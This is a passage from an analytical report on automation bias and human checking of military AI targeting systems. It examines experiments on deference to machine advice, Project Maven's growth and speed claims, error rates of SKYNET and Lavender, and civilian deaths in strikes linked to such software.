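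The figures of about 45 per cent look less reliable as a measure of algorithm aversion. By the same reasoning, the public failed to switch in about 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice, and it seems implausible that people rejected good advice that often. The count probably includes rounds in which the first answer was right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If so, the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

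Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected the result. A safeguard that only trains analysts to doubt the machine could make such errors more likely.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, sex and age. But they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were also already more doubtful about AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while in the comparison group more agreed than disagreed.

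The experiment provides some evidence that people with relevant training can avoid being misled by a wrong flag. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the design gave respondents no chance to notice items the AI had missed. The most direct evidence from a military group therefore concerns only false alarms and other wrong labels.

#### Experts and crowd workers

A review of studies on AI explanations gives another reason to expect analysts to do better than the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online jobs, and gave them tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. Workers there have an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no automation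 bias used experts on tasks that matched their work, and similar studies that did find it had much weaker evidence.

This suggests that part of the automation bias in experiments comes from people who have no reason to check. Few of the studies seem to resemble surveillance work, where an analyst may review similar clips for a whole shift. According to the review, difficult predictions can also increase automation bias. A label such as "truck" is fairly easy to check against a clear picture, but "vehicle belonging to an armed group" may be as hard to verify as a prediction.

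### What reduces the errors

Skitka tested several remedies with 144 students on the same flight task. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The students also received one of three kinds of training:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check the aid | 3.31 |
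| Taught about both kinds of error and told to check | 2.59 |

Only teaching students about the errors made a statistically significant difference, and that group still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. The order to check and the on-screen reminder had no significant effect. Nothing Skitka tried reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A rule that analysts "must verify" every flag may therefore change little. A course on automation bias may help analysts deal with wrong flags but not help them notice what the software left out.

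It is surprising that the second person didn't help. If two people each independently missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events, both would miss the same event less than 10 per cent of the time. But people who share a task may each rely on the other or on the machine. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment didn't test a partner whose only job was checking. An Air Force video crew, with one analyst watching and another typing reports, may be more like these pairs than like two independent reviewers.

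Adding a second searcher has done little to help people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve detection, including pairing searchers and making people respond more slowly. The only one that worked was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. An agency could imitate it by starting a shift with old clips that contain many known targets, but it would have to accept more mistaken reports.

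Managers might also hide clips with known targets among real ones, to keep analysts alert and measure what they miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a version of this and found that inserted test cases did not raise detection above the level that double screening achieved. The test cases still give managers a figure for recall, at least for targets like the planted ones. In the paper on eye-movement feedback, showing people where they had looked did not improve their searches. By contrast, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity still affected their performance more than reward did.

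#### Reliability, explanations and deciding first

Software that displays its reliability could help people decide when to check it, provided the figure is right. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had assigned right and wrong advice to tested and untested advisers alike, so the label did not indicate which advice was better. Believing the label was sensible, but the cadets' response also shows that an unjustified claim of thorough testing could make analysts less critical. The Air Force's missile-recognition program was overconfident, so its score would have misled anyone who relied on it.

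Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This effect could offset much of the benefit of a better detector. If a detector's share of wrong labels fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but analysts went from catching 80 per cent of them to catching only 20 per cent, the wrong labels that got past the analysts would fall from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent of the total. Final errors would fall by only a fifth, even though the software made four-fifths fewer. These catch rates are invented, and testers would need to measure the analyst and software together to find out whether something similar happens in practice.

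Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs in which people examine the evidence for themselves, and warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. If a detector labels an object "rifle", a close-up of the pixels that led to the label would give an analyst something to judge, but a written statement that the shape resembles a rifle might only make the label more persuasive. Neither explanation would help an analyst check a clip that the filter had withheld.

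Another remedy is to make analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments worked this way, and people usually kept their first answer. Skitka's students did not have to commit to an answer before seeing the aid's instruction, and they followed wrong instructions more often than people in the aircraft experiments did. The order of the steps may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks were very different and neither aircraft experiment included a group that saw the advice first. Still, a record of both judgements would show when an analyst had changed an answer and whether the change was an improvement. For video, an analyst could watch a sample of clips without the detector's boxes, mark what they contained, and then compare the marks with the detector's. This takes extra time, and the sample would have to include discarded clips to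 catch misses.

### What analysts ask for

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, consulted people in the field for a report called *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report found that machine learning could help analysts sort large amounts of data, but that how they handle the results depends heavily on their working environment. Technical explanations tended to concentrate on the mathematics. The report recommended giving analysts, data scientists and oversight bodies different explanations, each suited to their expertise. It also recommended that analysts help test prototypes and that data scientists be available to support them.

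These requests fit the experimental evidence fairly well. An analyst who helps test a detector could learn which objects it misses, and that is more useful than a general warning that it can make mistakes. But the recommendations come from consultation, and the summary doesn't report any measurement of whether such changes reduce errors. Anna Knack, the report's lead author, described the aim as an "appropriate level of trust" in the system. Judging whether analysts' trust is appropriate requires knowing how often the detector is right, as well as whether they say they trust it.

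The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), from CETaS, the Turing Institute's security research centre, says that bias, robustness and source validation matter as much for AI as for traditional sources of insight. Analysts normally trust a human informant more on some subjects than on others, and they could keep a similar record for a detector that was good at identifying trucks but poor at identifying people on foot.

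In *Promoting Ethical Awareness in Communication Analysis* (2022), Fischer, Miller and colleagues studied software for searching messages and calls, drawing on close work with criminal investigators in Germany. The paper is mainly a design analysis with an invented police case, so it does not tally what investigators said. Fischer and colleagues report that analysts increasingly worry about whether they can trust their systems. Analysts generally lack the expertise to work out how a machine-learning system reached its result, and some see the software as a competitor that disregards their experience.

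In the invented case, software flags the words "package" and "hospital" in a suspect's messages to his girlfriend. The officer can dismiss the flags because the full conversation shows that the words refer to a parcel delivery and a broken ankle. He then searches for other chats about "stamps", which turn out to be forged vaccination certificates, and finds two more suspects. He can do this because he has access to more than the messages that the software recommended. A drone analyst would need to be able to search discarded footage to do the same.

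Fischer and colleagues favour visual analytics, which combines machine learning with interactive displays. An analyst could change a threshold, see which items moved up or down, and then accept or undo the change. The software could also warn that a search was too narrow. These features can help analysts find omissions as well as wrong flags, but Fischer and colleagues offer little evidence on whether busy analysts would use them.

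They also point out that software can protect the privacy of people unconnected to a case, because nobody has to read their messages. This is an objection to auditing the material a filter discards, because reviewers may have to watch many hours of ordinary people going about their lives to find out whether the filter missed a truck. A small random sample would intrude less but give weaker evidence.

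In *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (2023), Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues had experts evaluate AI methods for weighing competing explanations of conflicting or incomplete information. Such tools could help an analyst consider why a truck stopped at a house, but they work on information someone has already gathered.

#### Pressure and time

Analysts sometimes accept a machine's answer that they believe is wrong. Fischer and colleagues describe police officers who follow software they disagree with, usually because superiors pressure them and they want to protect themselves if something goes wrong. This differs from automation bias because the officer has checked the result and found a problem. Better training would not help much. An analyst in that position needs to be able to reject a flag without justifying the rejection more thoroughly than an approval.

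Time pressure seems to increase reliance on advice, but the experiments do not isolate its effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten and hid more of the aircraft, so either change could be responsible. The effect might be larger in operations, where an analyst may have several feeds to watch, a commander waiting and limited time for each target. Extra time would not fully solve the problem, since making people search more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

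Interviews can reveal such pressures, but they are a poor way to measure how thoroughly people check. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" cues that had not been there. An analyst who honestly reports having looked at the whole frame before accepting a label may be mistaken in the same way. Researchers could compare the analyst's account with records of which clips the analyst opened, for how long, and whether they were replayed.

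Long-term use may also weaken the skill analysts need to check the software. Analysts learn to recognise faint signs of activity by looking at a lot of imagery, and Trajectory Magazine's *Human-On-The-Loop* argues that they will become less sensitive to those signs if software reduces the amount they view. This practitioner's argument is plausible but has no experiment behind it, and none of the experiments here lasted long enough to test it. If it is right, analysts who have used a good filter for years may be less able to recognise what it missed when they review the discarded imagery.

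## What is known of systems in use

Armed forces and their suppliers publish a good deal about how many people use their sorting software and how fast it works, but very little about how often it is wrong. Most figures on Maven come from Pentagon officials and Palantir, who know the system best but want Congress to keep funding it. Reporters' interviews are a partial check, though many of the sources are anonymous. The best-known error rates for military ranking systems are those of the NSA's SKYNET, which come from a leak, and Israel's Lavender, which come from unnamed officers.

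Even former insiders can know little about current operations. Jon Bateman once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Maven's team had briefed him. But in March 2026, a few weeks into the US war with Iran, he said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that he was not sure how the military was using AI in the war.

### How Maven outgrew drone video

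Maven's stated purpose in 2017 was to sort drone footage. Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that its first chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, and his backers also intended from the start to use AI for targeting. Her account draws on documents and long interviews with Cukor, so it deserves more weight than the official description from 2017.

Maven's developers had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, but the early detectors were poorly suited to this. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson said that Microsoft at one point found finer categories too difficult and reduced its list to two, people and vehicles. Experienced human screeners, by contrast, could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries.

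Cukor also wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot and get the coordinates of a target. He had expected Google to build it, but when Google decided not to renew its contract, he took the idea to Palantir, and the result was the Maven Smart System. According to Manson, it now brings together more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than fifty companies. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. It is also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

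Drone video is one of many feeds combined on the map, which makes its gaps harder to see. A road without a dot may be empty, the detector may have missed a truck there, or no drone may have flown over it. These three cases look the same unless the map also shows where drones have flown and what the software discarded.

US forces used the system in support of Ukraine from 2022, and in early 2024 it helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Bateman and Manson report that the Americans called what they passed to Ukraine "points of interest", a term for anything that does not meet the legal definition of a target. A US Central Command spokesperson has since used the same phrase for what AI tools produce in the Iran war. The term leaves the legal decision with whoever acts on the information, but that person may never see the footage that the software did not flag.

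NATO bought its own version in March 2025 and had deployed it across its operational command by August. By October, ten member states were seeking to use it for their own forces, according to Manson. If allies rely on the same detectors, they will tend to miss the same things, so agreement between two national headquarters would be weaker confirmation than it appears.

Maven has also been used in policing. US Customs and Border Protection was using it in September 2025 to detect people crossing the southern border, according to an extract in *Wired* from Manson's book. Most people the cameras record there are not combatants, so the balance between misses and false alarms differs from that in a war. No public document gives the threshold the agency uses.

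### Users and status at the end of 2026

The number of users has grown quickly, though not all the figures measure the same thing. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), gave a figure of 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Manson told Democracy Now! in March 2026 that there were more than 25,000 accounts, but she may have had an older figure. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 for mid-2026 by extending Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so its estimate is not an independent count.

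Maven has more account holders than regular users. In 2024, Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 of their holders logged in at least a few times a week. At the same rate of 19 per cent, 100,000 accounts would mean about 19,000 regular users. The Marine Corps figure is more useful because it counts people who used the system over a set period. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines did so in one month of summer 2026.

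Since 1 October 2026, every Marine command, including the reserves, has been able to get Maven accounts. The announcement encouraged commands to name someone to lead the system's introduction and promised an implementation plan later, so units could start using Maven before they had the plan.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the defence budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report based on the letter itself, is good evidence of the order but does not show whether the Pentagon carried it out on time. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, still described it as a directive. Whitworth had already called "NGA Maven" a programme of record in 2024, as ExecutiveGov (2024) reported, but he meant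 his agency's part of the work, which includes the detection models. Feinberg's order concerned Palantir's platform.

The order also moved oversight of the platform from the NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley leads. In September Stanley called Maven's results "magic on the battlefield". Because the official who oversees the system is also one of its main advocates, his figures need outside confirmation.

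### Intelligence without human hands

In September 2025, Politico reported Whitworth's claim that by June 2026 Maven would use language models to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. No public statement appears to confirm that this happened on schedule. The plan may have changed, since Whitworth left the agency in November 2025 and Feinberg moved the platform elsewhere four months later.

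Something similar was already in use before the deadline. According to ExecutiveGov, Whitworth had said that the NGA was routinely issuing machine-generated products, with a template stating that no human hands had touched them. Station HYPO, a blog that appears to have reposted a news report, quotes him as saying that no person took part in sending them out either. The blog is a weak source, but the two accounts agree. It is unclear from either account whether a language model wrote these products or software filled in a form with detections, such as a count of ships in a port.

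The label is useful because it shows a commander that nobody has checked the product, but it cannot show what the product has omitted. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), Whitworth accepted that a predicted threat needed some corroboration before anyone briefed a commander or the president. That check applies only to threats the software reports, so it cannot reveal one the software has missed.

The nearest known example from 2026 is a tool that specialists at US Transportation Command built in Maven. It summarises the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five hours of staff time, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. The specialists had 24 hours to produce a first version of each tool, and about half of the 33 tools remained in use. The figures come from another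 outlet's interview with one official and, according to the article, have not been verified. The article is decent evidence that commanders receive machine-written summaries, but these summaries describe the command's own aircraft rather than an enemy.

It is also unclear which language models did what in the Iran war. Press reports in March credited Anthropic's Claude with helping to suggest and prioritise targets. In June, Stanley said in a court declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok had helped the military strike 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Both accounts could be right if Maven used several models. The Pentagon has since ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use, and Palantir says that Maven now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and others. Analysts' knowledge of what one model omits might not apply to its replacement.

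### What the speed figures mean

The most specific claim about speed comes from a senior targeting officer, who told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The figures are his own estimate, not the result of a timed test, and they exclude the work others did before a target reached him.

In 45 seconds, an officer can look at a still picture, read a label and check a location against a list of protected sites. Watching the invented 40-second clip of the pickup once would leave five seconds to decide, with no time to replay the moment when someone got out, look at the previous day's footage or ask another analyst. A final decision in 45 seconds may be reasonable if colleagues have already done all this, but if each of them assumes that someone else has, the officer approves a target that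 nobody has examined properly.

An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. A single anonymous source is weak support for such precise figures, and the official did not say what counted as being able to hit a target.

The pace in Iran was much lower. These totals for targets struck come from officials and from Manson, who may not all have counted in the same way:

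| Period from the start of the war | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 10 days | About 6,000 | 600 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | 342 |

Over 38 days, the average was about 7 per cent of the supposed capacity. The total also does not show how many of the targets were found by Maven. Armed forces prepare target lists in advance, and many of the first day's strikes probably came from one.

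The old baseline of under 100 targets a day is also doubtful. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The baseline therefore probably refers to targets found during the fighting, and comparing it with a first day of prepared strikes would exaggerate what the software achieved.

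Sankar also claimed that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for 2,000 targets, twice as many, in two weeks. Working twelve hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. The claim comes from a company selling the system, and it does not include how many of the targets a second person checked.

How much time reviewers have depends on how many there are, as this calculation shows for round-the-clock work:

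| Targets a day | Time for each with 1 reviewer on duty | Time for each with 20 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 342 | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

A fast system can leave room for careful checking if an army keeps enough people to do it. Reviewers would have less time for each target in practice, because they also have to examine the targets they reject. In exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, however, a main selling point of Maven was that it needed fewer people. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff. The quoted assessment covers only performance and staffing, but exercise organisers could also measure how many targets the cell missed, because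 they know where they placed them.

Only some of those 2,000 people were checking pictures, and many of the rest probably moved data between systems. But a second person who happens to handle the same information sometimes notices an error, and that is less likely to happen in a cell of 20.

### The defenders' case

Supporters of Maven compare it with what it replaced. Speaking of humans in war, Cukor told Manson, "They're materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired." Bateman and Manson report that, in one early example, five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot, and that Maven later began to detect people whom human screeners had not seen. On this view, a filter that misses some trucks is still better than relying on a tired screener or leaving archived footage unwatched.

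The volume of data makes this argument stronger every year. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with directing analysts to what is abnormal. According to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, the software helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. This figure measures volume, and if the analysts worked the same hours, each image received about 29 per cent less time on average, although the software may have removed mostly images that needed no attention.

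Cukor offers a better answer to worries about speed. He said in March 2026 that before such systems, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that was true of the targeting officer's two minutes, the officer had less than four seconds for analysis, and would have far more in 45 seconds with the data already on screen. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection and describe intelligence work in general, but they show why a shorter decision is not necessarily more careless. To settle the point, testers would need to record what officers look at before they approve a target, with and without Maven.

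Defenders also argue that the old methods killed people by mistake. Cukor wanted US forces to hit fewer civilians, allies and American troops by accident, and he used this argument to persuade the leaders of Clarifai, an early contractor. According to Inside Story, he accepted the conditions that people would make the final targeting decisions and that the laws of war would apply to AI as to any other method. Palantir likewise says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

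Cukor's most disputed argument was that the military should use AI in real wars before it was reliable, because only use would improve it. Operations reveal problems no laboratory would, such as those caused by snow in Ukraine. But operations mostly reveal false alarms, so use in the field does little to reduce misses unless someone also reviews the discarded footage. Cukor later told Manson that the technology had "dark parts" and that its users should make sure they knew its flaws.

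The defenders are right about the comparison, and their evidence that Maven finds things people overlooked is credible, but it does not show that Maven has reduced mistaken strikes. The Pentagon would have to publish error rates from before and after Maven's introduction to show that, and it has published only how much faster the work has become.

### SKYNET: couriers in phone records

The NSA's SKYNET program searched Pakistani phone records for possible terrorist couriers, ranking people by how closely their phone use resembled that of known couriers. The evidence comes from NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. Because the slides are internal documents, they are strong evidence of how the agency tested the program, but they do not show how the agency later used the results.

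The software examined patterns such as travel, calls and changes of SIM card. At a threshold that missed half of the known couriers, the slides gave a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, and 0.008 per cent for an improved version. Both sound tiny:

| False-alarm rate | People wrongly flagged, of 55 million | Share of flags that are wrong, if there are 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 99.5% |
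| 0.008% | 4,400 | 90% |

The figure of 1,000 couriers is an assumption. With fewer, an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

The agency had only seven known couriers. It trained the software on six and checked whether the software could find the seventh among 100,000 other people. In a 2016 Ars Technica article, Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known cases to train or test such a model, and that the result would be worthless if the agency had used the same records for both. With so few cases, a program that finds three of seven couriers could plausibly have a true recall anywhere between 10 and 82 per cent, even if the seven are typical. They may not be, because couriers who had escaped the agency's notice may have used their phones differently.

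A list on which nine in ten names are wrong can still be useful to analysts who investigate each name as a lead, but it would be indefensible as a list of targets. The slides do not prove that the agency used it to choose targets.

### Lavender: a list of suspected fighters

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

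Early in the war, according to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its wide use. A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. That rate covers only the names on the list and excludes any fighters Lavender missed.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or seventeen twelve-hour shifts. The check would catch a woman marked by mistake, because the armed groups had no women among their fighters, but it would miss a man marked by mistake, such as a policeman or a relative using a fighter's old phone.

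One officer said that the training data had included civil defence workers, so people in similar jobs could receive high scores. Another said that the number of suspects rose and fell with the score that commanders required. A person could therefore become a suspected fighter, or stop being one, without any change in behaviour.

The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one. It said that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. This may partly be a dispute over words, since a database can also contain scores. But the officers' account of 20-second approvals and the army's account of independent examination cannot both describe the same practice. Six people with direct experience agreed on specific details, which is fairly strong evidence that the 20-second approvals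 took place. The evidence for the 10 per cent figure is weaker, because the sample, the reviewers' questions and the answers are not public.

### What carries over to drone video

The error rates of the three systems are easy to confuse because they do not measure the same thing:

| | Maven | SKYNET | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks or marks | Objects and places | People | People |
| Main public evidence | Officials, Palantir and reporters | Leaked slides | Six unnamed officers |
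| False alarms | No rate for current operations | 0.008 to 0.18% of everyone scanned | About 10% of people marked |
| Misses | No rate for current operations | 50% of known couriers | Not reported |
| Time for a human decision | 45 seconds, by one officer's estimate | Not reported | About 20 seconds, by officers' accounts |

Assuming there were 1,000 couriers, nine in ten of SKYNET's flags would be wrong, compared with one in ten of Lavender's, even though SKYNET's best false-alarm rate looks more than a thousand times lower. To interpret a similarly small percentage for a drone filter, a reader needs to know whether it is a share of all the clips scanned or of the clips shown.

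Other lessons also apply to video. A handful of known examples cannot establish recall for a rare target, whether a courier or a new kind of missile launcher. If the training labels define a category loosely, the software will apply that loose definition to everything it ranks. Commanders who want more targets can get them by lowering a threshold.

The main difference between drone video and phone records is that an analyst can look at the video. If a detector labels a shed as a truck, a few seconds with the picture may be enough to correct it. No picture shows that a person is a courier, so an analyst who doubts a phone-based score has to investigate that person's life. A twenty-second review is therefore a much weaker check on a score like Lavender's than on a label such as "truck". Drone video has narrower coverage, however, because the aircraft films only where someone sends it, while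 phone records cover nearly everyone who carries a phone.

Fusing drone footage with other data makes the footage less useful as a check. If a drone goes to a house because of a score based on phone records, the analyst can confirm from the footage that a truck arrived, but not that the person inside belonged on the list.

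## Case reports: when a machine's flag preceded a strike

Reporters have linked Maven to three US operations that killed, or reportedly killed, civilians: a 2019 raid in Syria, air strikes in Iraq in 2024 and the bombing of an Iranian school in 2026. The Pentagon has published very little about the software's role in any of them. A comparison published in November 2026 covers civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there, but it cannot show which strikes involved the software.

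### A vehicle near Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from the olive press where all three had been working, he later told the US broadcaster NPR. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

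Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book about the programme. The reconstruction therefore combines Manson's account of the detection with NPR's account of the three men. Shabibi writes that Maven detected "a vehicle" as Barakat's was passing through the village, which implies, but doesn't quite establish, that the two were the same. The time and place make this likely, but the US military has not confirmed it.

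No public account describes what anyone checked between the detection and the strike. It isn't known how long the crew watched the vehicle, or whether they thought they saw weapons.

If it was the same vehicle, the detector correctly marked it, and a benchmark would count that as a hit. Maven's supporters cite cases like this, in which the software detects something that people overlooked. But a box labelled "vehicle" doesn't show who is inside. In the middle of a raid, a crew could easily mistake an unexpected vehicle for enemy reinforcements. Without Maven, they might never have noticed it. Better recall gave them another decision to make under pressure, and an agency that recorded only detection errors would count the result as a success.

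The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. They might show what the crew saw, and therefore whether Maven had drawn their attention to a threat or to three labourers on their way home.

### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, 2024

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that the command had used computer vision for the air strikes of February 2024 "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilian harm, describes this as the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians in Iraq. Airwars identified one as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student.

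The official death count later changed. In late 2024 the US military wrote that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an article from The Independent reposted by Newswav. In July 2025 a Pentagon report confirmed the death of one adult man. A US Air Force general also signed a condolence letter to al-Rawi's family.

His link to Maven is much less certain than his death. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in air strikes that the US had acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI. But Moore was talking about the strikes as a group. The software might have found the target where al-Rawi died, confirmed one that analysts already knew about, or contributed only to other targets. The Independent reports that Central Command later said it "did not know".

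Even a confirmed link would not prove that the software had made an error, because a bomb can kill a bystander at a target that analysts and software both identified correctly. To find out what happened here, an investigator would need to know what first drew attention to the site, which model produced any detection, and what the analyst did with it. Palantir's detection records have a field for the model, but it is optional. If Central Command did not know because nobody had recorded these things, no later inquiry can recover them.

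### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175 and reported that the military had attributed the strike to a "targeting error". A prosecutor in Minab later counted 156 dead, including 73 boys and 47 girls (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). By this count more boys than girls died, although early reports often described the school as a girls' school.

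The fullest account of the causes is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. It draws on more than two dozen unnamed people, including officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Many other outlets have repeated these findings, but they rely on the same officials, so they add little confirmation.

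#### How the error survived

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated its entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

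Outdated imagery is only part of the explanation. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But the walls and the pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than that, or they were too coarse to show such details, or nobody looking for a military base recognised what was visible. Newer images would have helped in the first case but not necessarily in the last.

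#### What Maven did and what people expected of it

Planners entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. How Maven ranked the targets is not public, but the hypothetical scoring rule described earlier shows how a mislabelled site could be ranked at the top. A site falsely labelled "naval headquarters" would get a high importance weight. Because the rule ignores the age of a record, one that nobody had checked for years would rank as highly as one checked last week.

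Officials involved in the inquiry said some people at Central Command had expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying weaknesses in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with Palantir's contracts added that users' ideas of what such tools do often differ from what the contract says. If staff believed that the software checked its sources, they would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which would be an example of automation bias.

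After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. These functions have already caught some anomalies, according to one person familiar with the work. Software could therefore do at least part of what the staff had expected, but nobody had built that into Maven before the strike.

There was also less human checking than before. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and the order for a massive opening attack left less time to finalise them. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine, though not compulsory, and Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one. At 30 minutes per target, one specialist working twelve-hour days would need about six weeks to review the roughly 1,000 targets hit on the first day, while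 ten would need just over four days. Officials had also chosen not to involve the team in planning, so extra staff alone might not have led to a review. It is also unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

#### The investigations and the AI link

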